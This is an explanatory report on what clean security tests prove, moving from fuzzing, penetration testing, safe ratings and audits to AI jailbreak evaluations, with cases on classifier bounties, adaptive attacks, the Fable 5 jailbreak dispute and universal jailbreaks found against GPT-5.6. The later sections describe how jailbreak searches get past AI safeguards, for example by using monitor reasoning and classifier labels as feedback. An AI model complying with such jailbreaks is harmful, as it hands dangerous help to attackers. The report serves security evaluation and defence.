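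Researchers are still working out when to trust these estimates. *Extrapolating Coverage Rate in Greybox Fuzzing* (2024) is about predicting how fast a fuzzer will reach new code. Such predictions would help an owner who wants to stop once the fuzzer finds fewer than, say, ten new branches in 15 minutes. Attanayake, Liyanage and colleagues examine the hypothesis that adaptive bias is smallest when the number of behaviours that have occurred exactly once equals the number that have occurred exactly twice. On libjpeg-turbo, 95 behaviours had occurred exactly once and 42 exactly twice after 24 hours, so by that standard it was too early to trust the estimated total.

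### Why the last flaws cost the most

Suppose a random input triggers one of a program's flaws one time in 1,000, a second flaw one time in 10,000, a third one time in 100,000, and so on. A tester needs about 1,000 inputs to find the first flaw, and each further flaw takes ten times as many inputs as the one before. If a million inputs revealed four flaws, the fifth will take about ten million.

In *Fuzzing*, Böhme and Falk (2020) found this pattern in real software, using more than four years of computing time to fuzz almost 300 open-source programs. Doubling the number of machines halved the time needed to find the same vulnerabilities. With 512 machines instead of one, a search of five hours and 40 minutes would take less than a minute. But when the search time stayed the same, each doubling added roughly the same number of new vulnerabilities, so the number of machines needed to find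 each additional one grew exponentially.

They simulated the larger numbers of machines rather than running them. For twice as many machines, they divided all the recorded times by two, which assumes that machines can share every discovery instantly. Real machines would do somewhat worse. The pattern also had exceptions. For three of the six programs they fuzzed with AFL, even exponentially more machines did not produce a steady gain. On another, progress suddenly sped up late in the campaign.

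Böhme and Falk illustrate what this means for defenders with a hypothetical case. Google fuzzes its software on 25,000 machines for a month and finds nothing new. It then uses 100 times as many machines (2.5 million), finds five critical bugs and fixes them. An attacker running the same fuzzer on 100 times as many again (250 million) would find at most five more in a month.

They also say that an attacker with only twice Google's larger number of machines would have at most about a 15 percent chance of finding one. That estimate seems too low. If each hundredfold increase in machines reveals five bugs, each doubling should reveal about 0.75 on average, so the attacker would have roughly an even chance of finding at least one.

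In either case, a defender who has searched hard is fairly safe from an attacker who searches the same way with similar resources. An attacker with a different method may still find the remaining flaws easily.

### Would the defender find the attacker's bug?

Ross Anderson, a computer scientist at Cambridge, was more pessimistic about defenders. In *Why Information Security is Hard* (2001), he imagined a product with a million bugs, each taking an average of a billion hours of testing to find. An attacker who tests for 1,000 hours can expect to find one bug. A defender who tests for ten million hours, 10,000 times as long, can expect to find about 10,000. That is 1 percent of the total, so the defender has only a 1 percent chance of having found the attacker's bug.

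The result depends on how many bugs there are. Suppose the attacker still finds one bug per 1,000 hours, but the product has only 10,000 bugs, so each takes ten million hours to find on average. The defender then has a 63 percent chance of finding the attacker's bug. With 100 bugs, the defender would almost certainly find them all. Anderson's calculation is therefore a much stronger warning about large, complicated products than about small ones.

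It also assumes that all bugs are equally hard to find. If some are easier, the attacker and the defender will both tend to find those, so their discoveries will overlap more often. We can check this against records of how often two parties find the same vulnerability.

*Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (Ablon and Bogart, 2017), from the research organisation RAND, studied more than 200 zero-day vulnerabilities, which are flaws that the software's maker doesn't know about. It estimated that outsiders find and disclose about 5.7 percent of a private stockpile in a year. If that rate stayed constant, about three quarters would still be secret after five years. *Taking Stock* (Herr, Schneier and Morris, 2017) used a different set of more than 4,300 vulnerabilities and estimated that at least two parties independently find 15 to 20 percent of them within a year.

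Part of the difference probably comes from what the researchers counted. Ablon and Bogart could see only the discoveries that became public, not those that another government or criminal group kept secret, so their figure may be too low. Herr, Schneier and Morris used reported flaws, which are probably easier to find than those an attacker keeps secret for years.

Both figures are well above Anderson's 1 percent, which suggests that people tend to find the same flaws. But they measure something slightly different, since neither compares one attacker with one defender who has a known number of hours. Even the higher rate gives the owner little comfort, because at least 80 percent of the vulnerabilities one party finds remain unknown to everyone else in the data for a year, although many people are looking.

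### Forecasting rare answers from a language model

Testers can measure how close a language model came to failing by estimating the probability that a prompt produces a harmful answer. They can do this by sampling many answers or by calculating how likely the model is to produce a particular text. These estimates can help them find risks that a single try would almost certainly miss, such as a prompt that produces a harmful answer one time in a million.

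Erik Jones, Meg Tong and colleagues use this in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025). They estimate the probability of a harmful answer for each prompt in a small test and track how the highest probability grows with the number of prompts. They then extend the trend to the number of prompts the model will receive in use. Their method comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that engineers use to estimate the worst flood in a century from a few decades of records.

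Suppose the most dangerous of 100 prompts produces a harmful answer one time in a million (10<sup>−6</sup>), and the most dangerous of 10,000 prompts does so one time in 10,000 (10<sup>−4</sup>). The exponent has shrunk by a third. If it shrinks by another third with each hundredfold increase in prompts, the kind of trend the method assumes, the most dangerous of a million prompts will produce a harmful answer about one time in 460. Someone who came across that prompt could probably get the answer by repeating it several hundred times. Yet a test that sent each of the 10,000 prompts once would almost certainly have produced a clean result.

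Jones and colleagues found that they could forecast harmful behaviour for up to a thousand times as many prompts as they had used to make the forecasts. They checked the forecasts against larger sets of similar prompts. The harmful behaviours included giving instructions for dangerous chemicals and choosing actions that would give the model more power.

Such a forecast assumes that people will send prompts like the testers' and that the trend among the worst prompts will continue. The first assumption may come close to holding for ordinary users, but it won't hold for attackers, who change their prompts until one works. A new jailbreak can also raise the probability for thousands of requests at once, and the developer would then need to test again with prompts that use it.

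## How do established security practices decide that testing has gone far enough?

Few owners collect the data needed to estimate what a search has missed. In most fields, testers stop because a rule allows them to, and none of the rules below is based on calculating the chance that testers have missed a flaw.

| Practice | When testing can stop | What the number rests on |
|---|---|---|
| Penetration tests under US government guidance | After one test a year | Cost, and the risk of damaging the system |
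| Penetration tests for card payments | After a test every 12 months and after each significant change | Convention |
| Threat-led tests of EU financial firms | After at least 12 weeks of attacks, every three years | Convention, which regulators can adjust for risk |
| Burglary tests of safes | After a set number of minutes' work with stated tools | Convention |
| Common Criteria certification | After a check of every suspected flaw that the chosen level of attacker could exploit | Expert judgement |
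| Public attacks on ciphers | Never, although competitions have deadlines | Convention |
| Audits of smart contracts | After as many audits as the developer pays for | Cost |

### Tests by the calendar

*Technical Guide to Information Security Testing and Assessment* (Scarfone, Souppaya and colleagues, 2008) told US government agencies that a penetration test once a year "may be sufficient", because such tests are expensive and use real attacks that can harm a working system. Neither reason shows that a system will stay secure for a year. The guide calls an assessment a snapshot and recommends cheaper scans between penetration tests. If an agency can't afford all its planned tests, the guide suggests considering a narrower scope, which would mean that each clean result covers less.

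Scarfone and colleagues do base one of their intervals on the threat. If staff have to change their passwords every 90 days, for example, a stolen password is of little use to an attacker who needs longer than that to crack it. They therefore suggest that the agency run its own password cracker at intervals that match the lifetime of a password.

The retailer from the earlier example takes card payments, so it has to follow PCI DSS, the card industry's security standard. The current rule requires a test for attacks from inside the network at least once every 12 months and after any significant upgrade or change, according to WithPCI's *11.4.2 Internal penetration testing is performed*. The interval is the same for attacks from outside. The tester can be an employee who is qualified and organisationally independent. After fixing an exploitable flaw, the retailer must retest the repair, as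 Security Arsenal's *PCI DSS penetration testing requirements (Requirement 11.4)* explains. Companies that provide services to others must test the barriers around card data every six months, according to the PCI Security Standards Council's *How often must service providers test penetration testing segmentation controls*.

The 12-month rule is meant to keep up with new attacks and to make sure that changes don't introduce unknown vulnerabilities. This is a good reason to test again after a change, but it doesn't explain why the interval is 12 months rather than 8 or 16.

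The duty to retest also depends on which changes the owner considers significant. If the retailer updates its website every week but considers only two updates a year significant, it may test only three of about 52 versions. Three clean annual tests are equivalent to three campaigns against a single system only for flaws that were present throughout. At most one of those tests could have detected a flaw introduced in last month's update.

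Banks and insurers in the European Union must follow the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA). According to FMA's *DORA*, published by Austria's financial regulator, they must test critical systems at least once a year, test again after larger changes, and prove that they have fixed the vulnerabilities. The most important firms also need threat-led penetration tests, in which a red team imitates the attackers most likely to target that firm. Cyberday's *Article 26* puts these tests at least every three years, though the regulator can lengthen or shorten the interval based on the firm's risk.

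These tests are much longer than an ordinary penetration test. According to DORA TLPT's *DORA Article 26. Threat-Led Penetration Testing, in full*, the active attacks last at least 12 weeks. The red team then has four weeks to write its report, and attackers and defenders go through the attacks together. The European Central Bank's TIBER-EU framework provides a method for such tests. Legiscope points out that the red team has to attack the live systems, not a copy. Copies usually differ from the live system in ways that can hide vulnerabilities, according to Scarfone and colleagues.

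The legal text in Advisera's *DORA Chapter 4 Article 26* requires a firm that uses its own testers to hire external ones every three tests. With one test every three years, outsiders who might not share the staff's blind spots could come as rarely as once in nine years. Banks that the EU classes as significant must always use external testers.

At the end, the regulator issues an attestation that the test met the requirements, so that regulators in other countries can accept it. The attestation does not confirm that the firm is secure. A regulator can check from the documents whether the test was carried out properly, but would need to know the testers' detection probability to judge the firm's security.

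### Minutes against a safe

UL, a US testing organisation, rates safes by how long they withstand an attack. Its standard for burglary-resistant safes, UL 687, has ten classes, which UL (2009) sets out. Five of them show how the system works:

| Class | What the testers may use | Minutes | What they attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| TL-15 | Tools | 15 | Door and front |
| TL-30 | Tools | 30 | Door and front |
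| TRTL-30 | Tools and torches | 30 | Door and front |
| TRTL-60X6 | Tools and torches | 60 | Door and body |
| TXTL-60X6 | Tools, torches and explosives | 60 | Door and body |

In the TL tests, two people attack the safe, according to American Security Safes' *UL Rated Safes*. The clock runs only while a tool is touching the safe, as the retailer Safe and Vault Store explains, so a burglar who stops to change tools or listen for noises will need longer. The tests also define failure precisely. In RSC II, a lower class, the safe fails if the testers bypass the lock or make an opening of at least six square inches within ten minutes.

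A safe's rating gives a minimum time for breaking into it, which the owner can compare with how long guards take to respond. If they arrive 20 minutes after an alarm, a TL-30 safe should resist a break-in until then, but a TL-15 safe may not. Insurers may also require a TL-rated safe for some levels of coverage, according to American Security Safes' *A TL Rated Safe Guide*. Owners can therefore choose a class based on cost, even though 15, 30 and 60 minutes look like just round numbers.

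By the earlier calculation, one clean campaign is compatible with a system that 19 out of 20 equally capable teams would break. People still trust a single test of a safe, probably because the testers know how to cut through steel and mainly need to measure how long it takes. Two competent teams with the same drill should get similar results.

The test is much weaker evidence about tricks that nobody has thought of. According to Safe and Vault Store, UL uses the same tools and usually the same group of engineers for TL-15 tests. This makes the ratings comparable, but all the tests may miss the same attacks. If a burglar discovers a way to open a particular lock in one minute, it no longer matters that drilling through the door takes 30 minutes.

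### Effort instead of time

Safe ratings measure working time, but for computers, elapsed time can be a poor measure of how hard someone tried to break in. A system that nobody attacks can run for years without a breach, however weak it is. *Towards Operational Measures of Computer Security* (Littlewood, Brocklehurst and colleagues, 1993) therefore proposed measuring attackers' effort, including their money, time, skill and experience, as the security counterpart to the time a program runs before it fails.

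Effort includes work that the owner never sees, such as practising on another copy of the system. It can also describe attacks that take no time, such as a bribe, whose chance of success depends on its size.

Littlewood and colleagues contrasted the security levels of the time, such as those in the US government's Orange Book, with a measure based on effort. The levels reflected the safeguards that designers had built in. Such safeguards probably help, but a system with a higher level is not necessarily harder to break into. The effort-based measure would be the average effort needed for a breach, or the chance of withstanding an attack of a given size.

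To predict how often breaches will happen, the owner also has to know how much effort attackers will spend. Suppose a breach takes 1,000 hours of work on average. If attackers together spend ten hours a month on the system, the owner can expect a breach about every eight years. If the system stays the same but becomes a popular target, and attackers spend 500 hours a month on it, the owner can expect a breach every two months.

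Clean tests can put a lower limit on the effort needed. If the effort before a breach follows an exponential distribution with mean μ, the chance of T hours of testing without a breach is

e<sup>−T/μ</sup>.

The chance that testers fail to break in during T hours is 5 percent when μ, the average time they need to break in, is about T/3. After 300 clean hours, the owner can therefore say with 95 percent confidence that such testers would need at least 100 hours on average to break in. The formula depends only on total hours, so three teams working 100 hours each give the same result as 30 teams working ten hours each.

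In 1997, Erland Jonsson and Tomas Olovsson used data from break-ins by students at Chalmers to propose that attackers go through three phases. They first learn about the system and rarely succeed. Then they try standard attacks, and most breaches happen in this phase. Once these run out, they have to invent new attacks, and success becomes rare again. The data fitted an exponential distribution only in the standard attack phase.

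Thirty teams with ten hours each might therefore spend most of their time learning, so their clean results would be weak evidence that the system can withstand people who already know what to do. A single team with 300 hours might finish the standard attacks in the first 100. Its clean result would then be good evidence that the system withstands standard attacks, but the owner could not use the formula to work out how long it takes to invent a new attack.

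Effort is also hard to measure. *A Quantitative Approach to Computer Security from a Dependability Perspective* suggests that a measure of it would have to combine the attacker's education, skill and experience with computer time, time online and hours of work. Littlewood and colleagues recommended starting with systems that need only modest security, because researchers can observe enough breaches of those to study them. Very secure systems provide the least data, although their owners have the most use for such measurements.

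### Points for an attack

Common Criteria, an international scheme for certifying products such as smartcards, uses a rough version of this idea. Evaluators give each attack a score for the effort it takes, called its attack potential. Their manual, Common Criteria's *CEM:2022* (2022), names five factors:

- the time needed to find the flaw and exploit it,
- technical expertise,
- knowledge of the product, from public information to closely guarded secrets,
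- opportunity, meaning how long the attacker needs access and to how many samples,
- equipment.

The evaluator adds up the points for all five factors. *Security Risk Analysis Methodologies for Automotive Systems* (2023) describes a version for cars in which an attack that takes up to a week scores 1 point, one that takes up to six months scores 10, and one that takes longer scores 19. Needing an expert adds 6 points, while an attack that anyone could carry out gets no extra points. A total of up to 9 means an attacker with "basic" potential could succeed. The next levels are enhanced-basic (10 to 13), moderate (14 to 19), high (20 to 24) and beyond high (25 or more).

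Suppose the easiest attack on a product takes an expert five months, using public information and ordinary equipment, with unlimited access. That attack scores 16 points, so it requires an attacker with moderate potential.

The manufacturer chooses which attackers the product should withstand, and this determines how far the testing must go. At the fourth of five levels, the product has to withstand attackers with moderate potential. Evaluators must examine all the design documents they receive, rather than a sample, and list every potential vulnerability. They then test the ones that such an attacker might be able to exploit. If they find a flaw that only a stronger attacker could use, they report it, but the product can still pass.

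Testing therefore ends when the evaluators reach the end of their list, and the result depends on what they thought to put on it. The Swedish certification body FMV observes that evaluators will typically not recognise flaws that take very high attack potential to exploit. They may also overlook a flaw that is easy to exploit, so the score reflects the easiest attack that anyone thought of, which may not be the easiest that exists.

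The points are a matter of judgement. Common Criteria acknowledges that its values are "not mathematically proven" and may need adjusting for different products. Evaluators also often estimate the effort a full attack would take instead of carrying it out.

*Automotive Hardware Attacks* (2026) collects several criticisms of the method. Greiner and colleagues found that it gives inconsistent results that often don't match reality, partly because analysts interpret "opportunity" very differently. Schröder and Breier studied attacks on machine-learning models in automated driving and concluded that no single value can express the attacker's effort. Five months of work by an expert could receive the same score as nearly two weeks of work by an expert with some inside information and special equipment, but an owner might defend against them in completely different ways.

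### Years of public attack

Common Criteria evaluators don't look for weaknesses in encryption algorithms, so a certified product depends on other people to have checked them. Cryptographers publish their designs and invite everyone to attack them. A cipher that many experts have failed to break over many years has withstood far more effort than any owner could pay for, but nobody can say how much effort is enough.

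SIKE was a method for two computers to agree on a secret key. Its designers, who hoped it would withstand attacks by a quantum computer, based it on a scheme from 2011 and entered it in a NIST competition for new encryption standards in 2017. Microsoft offered $50,000 for breaking a smaller version. In July 2022, NIST advanced SIKE to the fourth round. Within weeks, the mathematicians Wouter Castryck and Thomas Decru published an attack that broke the smallest proposed version in about an hour on a single processor core.

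The examiners had a public design and years to study it, advantages that security testers rarely have. But the attack used a theorem from 1997 that nobody had applied to SIKE. Many of the examiners came from the same branch of mathematics, so they may have missed its relevance for the same reason.

The length of the scrutiny was also weaker evidence than it seems. By the reliability rule described earlier, a scheme that has survived for 11 years has about an 8 percent chance of failing in the twelfth. The rule treats every year as equal, but far more people examined SIKE once it was in the competition, so years are again a poor measure of effort.

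The competition still served its purpose, because testing continued after several clean rounds and SIKE was broken before NIST had made it a standard. A break after standardization would have been much more damaging.

### Audits of the code that failed

Smart contracts are blockchain programs that hold and transfer money. A thief who finds a flaw in one can often take the money within minutes, so developers commonly hire several firms to audit the code. They then publish the number of audits to reassure users.

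Euler, a lending platform, had been through ten audits by six firms when an attacker took about $197 million in March 2023. The flaw was in a function that let users donate money to the platform's reserves but didn't check whether they could still cover their debts afterwards. Euler had added this function in July 2022, after most of the audits. Only one audit, by Sherlock, is known to have covered it, and Sherlock acknowledged that its reviewer had missed the flaw.

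One clean audit is much weaker evidence than ten. The code was also open to public attack for eight months, with a reward of up to $1 million for reporting a flaw, but a thief could expect to make far more by exploiting the flaw than by reporting it.

Balancer, an exchange, lost more than $100 million in November 2025. Four firms had carried out 11 audits of the version that failed. The attacker exploited an error in how the program rounded certain amounts. The error made almost no difference to a single trade, but the attacker reduced the balances to tiny amounts and then combined many trades to turn it into a large profit.

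Some of the 11 audits dealt with other parts of the platform, so fewer than 11 teams examined the faulty calculation. But Balancer's code had been in use for years, unlike Euler's function, which was added too recently for most auditors to have seen it. At least one audit of Balancer, in 2022, covered the kind of pool that failed. An auditor could have read the rounding code and judged correctly that the error on one trade was negligible, without considering what thousands of such errors could do.

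The published number of audits is only an upper limit on how many campaigns the running code has withstood. To find the actual number, users have to compare each audit's scope and date with that code.

### What carries over to software and AI

The most useful thing to copy from safe ratings is the way they state a result. For example, testers could report that two experts with ordinary customer access and public tools worked for 200 hours without extracting an address. Readers can compare that claim with the attackers they worry about. The claim also needs a definition of success, equivalent to the six-square-inch opening for safes, such as a rule on whether half an address counts.

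GlobalPlatform, an industry body for secure chips and devices, is working on ratings of this kind for software. *Attack Expert Sub-TF and Certification at GlobalPlatform* (O'Donoghue, 2026) outlines three levels of attack that a product might have to withstand. A low-level attack is a short attempt with public tools and simple fuzzing by people who know little about the product. A medium-level attack takes significant expertise and adapted tools, and an advanced one also takes a lot of time. O'Donoghue considers the existing smartcard ratings a poor fit for connected devices because they focus on physical attacks and barely cover attacks that combine several flaws.

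The rating on a safe's door stays meaningful for years because the steel doesn't change. A chatbot can change every week, when its developer updates the model, rewrites its instructions or connects it to another database. Each change can introduce a flaw, so an old clean result may not apply to the current version. But the developer can also repair every copy of a chatbot at once, which is impossible with safes already in people's homes.

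People who test safes also work from a fixed list of tools, whereas the tools for attacking software keep improving. In the earlier example, an attack took an expert five months and scored 16 points. If a new AI agent let the same expert do it in a week, the attack would score only 7. Breaking the product would then require only a basic attacker instead of a moderate one, even though the product hadn't changed. O'Donoghue lists AI agents as a new topic in rating the time an attack takes. A rating by effort therefore needs a date and a list of the testers' tools, and the owner should repeat the test when much better tools appear.

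The biggest difference is that a digital attack can be copied. A burglar who needs 30 minutes for each safe needs 500 hours to open 1,000 of them. A prompt that makes the retailer's chatbot reveal addresses might also take 500 hours to find, but every later attacker can paste the same prompt in a few seconds.

For this reason, smartcard evaluators score the effort of finding an attack separately from the effort of repeating it. The Joint Interpretation Library's *Application of Attack Potential to Smartcards and Similar Devices* (2020) gives the example of an attacker publishing a script on the internet. It adds the two scores, however, and the total can hide how easy an attack is to repeat. On the scale that O'Donoghue presents, an attack that scores 26 points for finding and 5 for repeating totals 31, enough for the highest rating. Yet with a score of 5, a person with no expertise can sometimes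 repeat the attack in less than a day with standard equipment.

The damage from a copied attack depends on the design. O'Donoghue points out that smartcards often share a secret key, so extracting the key from one card can compromise a whole class of them. If each device has its own key, extracting one breaks only that device, unless the attacker finds an easy way to repeat the extraction on others. A chatbot that serves every customer from the same model is more like the cards with a shared key. Its owner needs to know how much effort the first successful attack takes, how little it takes to repeat, and how quickly the developer can stop it from working.

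## What has happened to AI systems that passed their security tests?

The universal jailbreak is the easiest attack on an AI model to copy. A jailbreak is a method of getting a model to give help that its safeguards should block, and a universal one works for most or all requests in a forbidden category. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), the safety report for one of its models, explains why the company worries less about narrower jailbreaks. A serious cyberattack takes dozens to hundreds of exchanges with the model, and an attacker who needs a new jailbreak for each one will spend far more and get worse results.

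A developer's report of a clean result often means only that testers found no universal jailbreak, though they may have found narrower ones. Since 2025, several systems have had a clean result of this kind from one group of testers and a very different result from another.

### A clean bounty and a public challenge

In early 2025, Sharma, Tong and colleagues at Anthropic described a defence in *Constitutional Classifiers*. A classifier is a separate AI system that checks the main model's inputs and outputs and blocks anything that looks harmful. Anthropic offered up to $15,000 to anyone who could get detailed answers to ten forbidden questions with a single jailbreak. 183 people spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more trying, and nobody succeeded. The earlier formula for clean hours gives 95 percent confidence that similar testers would need at least 1,000 hours on average to find such a jailbreak.

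The system they attacked was a prototype that refused too many harmless requests to be practical. In February 2025, Anthropic put a less strict version online and let the public attack it. After five days, more than 300,000 messages and an estimated 3,700 hours of work, four participants had passed all eight levels of the challenge, and one of them had found a universal jailbreak.

The first result could have been luck. If finding a universal jailbreak takes 3,700 hours on average, a 3,000-hour campaign will find none 44 percent of the time. But the second version was also less strict, and its attackers could read about the first round before they started. With only one campaign of each kind, we can't tell which of these mattered.

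Anthropic began using the classifiers with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. In 2026, Davies, Giglemiani and colleagues reported in *Boundary Point Jailbreaking of Black-Box LLMs* that a fully automated search had found universal jailbreaks against them without inside information about how they worked. The earlier testers had spent thousands of hours on the classifiers, but none had this method. The search sets off many warnings, so a developer who watches for suspicious accounts has a chance to stop it.

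### Attacks that adapt

The search by Davies and colleagues was adaptive, meaning it used the system's responses to choose its next attempt. For *The Attacker Moves Second* (October 2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues had used adaptive attacks to retest 12 published defences, some against jailbreaks and some against instructions that an attacker hides in material the model reads. Most of the original studies had reported that attacks almost never succeeded, but the adaptive attacks got past most of the 12 defences more than 90 percent of the time.

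The original studies had mostly used fixed sets of known attacks, or automated searches that weren't designed for the defence being tested. A defence can stop every attack in a fixed set and still fail against the first person who studies it. The 90 percent figure doesn't apply to commercial models, because most of the 12 were single defences and companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI now combine several.

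### Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), outsiders had spent more than 1,000 hours on a bug bounty without finding a universal jailbreak. One outside partner sent harmful requests about cyberattacks, some using 30 publicly known jailbreak techniques, and the model complied with none.

By the same formula as before, 1,000 clean hours mean that people like the bounty's participants would need at least 330 hours on average to find a universal jailbreak. But Anthropic disclosed in the same announcement that the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, had already "made progress towards one" in a brief first round of testing. A few days later, Quartz (2026) reported Anthropic's claim that thousands of hours of testing by the US government, the institute and others had found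 no universal jailbreak. Both statements can be true, but the earlier disclosure is more informative because it suggests that the institute's testers might have found one with more time.

On 12 June, the US government imposed export controls on Fable 5 and on Mythos 5, the same model with fewer safeguards, after learning that researchers at Amazon had found a way past Fable 5's safeguards. The controls barred foreign nationals from using the models, and Anthropic suspended access for everyone because it had no reliable way to check nationality. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that the researchers got the model to identify a number of software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one.

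In its first statement, Anthropic called the jailbreak narrow and said the same capability was widely available in other models. It later reported that several less capable models could find the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tried, including its own Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit code. Anthropic also showed Amazon's report to Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security. She said the government's response seemed "way out of line" with the report, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026).

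Amazon's discovery is consistent with the claim that the bounty produced no universal jailbreak. At launch, Anthropic had defined a universal jailbreak as a method that lets someone use the model as if it had no safeguards. By Anthropic's account, the researchers had unlocked only one kind of behaviour. Anthropic had also said in the system card for the two models that breaking the cyber safeguards was "extremely difficult (though not impossible)".

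But a customer could easily have taken the clean bounty to mean that nobody would get past the safeguards within a week, which turned out to be wrong. Anthropic says the jailbreak gave access only to routine defensive work, which the safeguards block as a precaution. This description fits the list of vulnerabilities better than it fits the exploit code. In a later post, Anthropic listed exploit development among the high-risk activities it expects Fable 5 to block, although security professionals also do it legitimately.

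The same post proposes a scale for rating jailbreaks from 0 to 4. The score depends on how far a jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it works for, how much effort it takes to use and how easy it is to discover. A jailbreak that adds nothing to existing tools scores zero regardless of the other three factors. If Anthropic's tests of other models are right, the Amazon jailbreak would probably score zero. A rating can change with time. If a jailbroken model had found the Log4Shell vulnerability in December 2021, before any other tool could, the jailbreak would have scored high. Today it would score zero, because every scanner detects that flaw. Anthropic is developing the scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others, but it published the draft after its own model became the subject of the dispute.

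Another dispute was about whether anyone had found a jailbreak for Fable 5 at all. Shortly after the launch, a hacker known as Pliny the Liberator claimed to have bypassed its restrictions and published screenshots. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* reports the company's reply that some of the answers did not come from Fable 5 and the rest contained only general information that was already public. Anthropic was judging an attack on its own product, and outsiders who see only screenshots can't check its verdict.

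Anthropic trained a new classifier that it says blocks the Amazon technique more than 99 percent of the time, although it also blocks harmless programming requests more often. According to Anthropic, US government testers agreed that both the old and new safeguards were extraordinarily strong. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Anthropic said nobody had yet found a universal jailbreak.

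### GPT-5.6 Sol

OpenAI tested GPT-5.6 Sol for much longer before releasing it on 9 July 2026. Its automated search for universal jailbreaks used more than 700,000 hours of processor time. The best jailbreak from this search initially worked on 10 percent of a set of hacking tasks, and on none after OpenAI improved the safeguards. Four private companies also tested the model for more than a month, and OpenAI says that before the launch it addressed everything they found.

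The UK AI Security Institute tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 in several rounds, and OpenAI made changes in response to the findings. In every round, the institute found universal jailbreaks for cyberattacks, often within hours. Some let the model work through long tasks such as developing exploits, apparently without making it less capable. OpenAI worked to reproduce and block each reported jailbreak, but the institute expects further testing to find similar ones. Stanislav Fort, who founded the AI security company AISLE, said that such repairs close specific attacks but leave the wider category open (Kahn and Forlini, 2026, *U.K. agency finds 'universal jailbreaks' unlock dangerous cyber capabilities of OpenAI's GPT-5.6*).

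The institute's testers had information that an ordinary attacker does not. They could read the reasoning of the AI monitor that decides whether to block an answer, knew the exact wording of the policy it applies, and could see immediately how the classifiers had labelled each attempt.

To see why such feedback helps, suppose a jailbreak has five parts and the tester has ten options for each. A tester who can see whether each part works separately needs at most 50 attempts to find the right combination, while one who learns only whether the whole jailbreak worked may need up to 100,000. Real safeguards are not this tidy, but the example shows how a search that takes hours with privileged access could take much longer without it.

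Privileged access makes a jailbreak easier to find, but people without that access may still be able to copy one that leaks. Such access also makes a clean result more valuable, because if skilled testers find nothing even when they can see how the safeguards respond, equally skilled attackers who can't will probably find nothing in the same time.

### FAR.AI's 1,500 attacks

A few days after GPT-5.6 Sol came out, FAR.AI, a research nonprofit in Berkeley, tested it and found no universal jailbreaks. FAR.AI ran the same attacks on Fable 5, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and SpaceXAI's Grok 4.5. The researchers collected 67 building blocks for jailbreaks, mostly from public sources, which can form more than 100 million combinations (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026, *AI Security Leaderboard*). A program chose 1,000 combinations at random, and an experienced red-teamer put together another 500.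 An attack counted as a universal jailbreak if it worked on at least 75 percent of the 72 test requests in one of five areas, such as chemical weapons or cyberattacks.

| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random attacks | Universal jailbreaks among 500 expert-chosen attacks | Average cost of finding one by random search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
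| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | over $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | over $14,000 |

The results for Grok and Gemini serve as a positive control, because they show that these attacks can work.

By the rule of three, 1,000 clean random attacks show with 95 percent confidence that at most about 0.3 percent of the possible combinations are universal jailbreaks, as FAR.AI measured them. Up to about 300,000 of the 100 million combinations could therefore still be universal jailbreaks. The limit also applies only to random combinations of these 67 building blocks, and an expert using the same blocks succeeded far more often. For Grok, 77 percent of the expert's attacks were universal jailbreaks, compared with 6 percent of the random ones. For Gemini, it was 46 percent compared with 2 percent.

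The expert's 500 attacks on Fable 5 and Sol also failed, which makes the clean results more convincing. But the expert and the random search did not test for very different flaws. On Grok and Gemini, both did best in the same areas, with a correlation of 0.93, so the expert seems to have exploited the same weaknesses more effectively. Both tests would miss any weakness that none of the 67 building blocks can reach.

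None of the 1,500 attacks was adaptive. Adaptive attacks cost much more to run, so Timm and colleagues left them for a later edition. They acknowledge that these attacks can be particularly effective against the best-defended models, where fixed attacks tend to stop making progress. The omitted methods include the search that Davies and colleagues had used against Anthropic's classifiers.

### Why the two results for Sol differ

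The UK institute and FAR.AI tested GPT-5.6 Sol within weeks of each other but under very different conditions:

| | UK AI Security Institute | FAR.AI |
|---|---|---|
| Result | Universal jailbreaks in every round | No universal jailbreaks |
| Version | Successive versions during development | The public version, after OpenAI's repairs |
| Access | The monitor's reasoning, the exact policy and the classifiers' labels | The paid service that any programmer can use |
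| Method | Experts who could learn from each attempt | 1,500 attacks chosen in advance |
| Tasks | Included long hacking tasks | Written answers to harmful requests |

Any of these differences could explain the results, and because they occurred together, we can't tell how much each one contributed. We could learn more by running FAR.AI's attacks on a version that the institute broke. If they failed there too, OpenAI's repairs would not be needed to explain FAR.AI's clean result, and the cause would more likely be differences in access, method or tasks.

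Test results can differ between versions of a model even without a repair. Timm and colleagues found that the expert had ten universal jailbreaks for biology on Grok 4.3 and none on Grok 4.5, so the older model's biology result would have been a poor guide to the newer one's. In the other four areas, Grok 4.5 had about as many as Grok 4.3 or more, so a clean result for biology would have been a poor reason to skip the other tests.

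FAR.AI's scoring could also have hidden some jailbreaks. An automated judge decided whether each answer was harmful, and a human check found that it missed 23.6 percent of the harmful answers. If it missed that share of every attack's successes, an attack would have to work on about 98 percent of requests to score 75 percent. In biology, where the judge missed a third, even an attack that always worked would score only about 67 percent on average. The real effect is probably smaller, because the judge won't miss the same share for every attack, and it did recognise the ten universal jailbreaks for biology on Grok 4.3.

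Timm and colleagues measured this error rate with answers from Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4.3. They also checked 200 answers from Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, but none were harmful, so they could not measure how often the judge misses a harmful answer from a well-defended model.

### What the $14,000 figure means

Timm and colleagues estimate how much an attacker with their tools would have to spend to find a universal jailbreak. The attacker tries the combinations in random order, tests each on eight requests and continues only with those that work on at least half. Attacks that pass need about a hundred tests to confirm that they are reliable. The total cost depends on the price of each test and how many combinations the attacker has to try.

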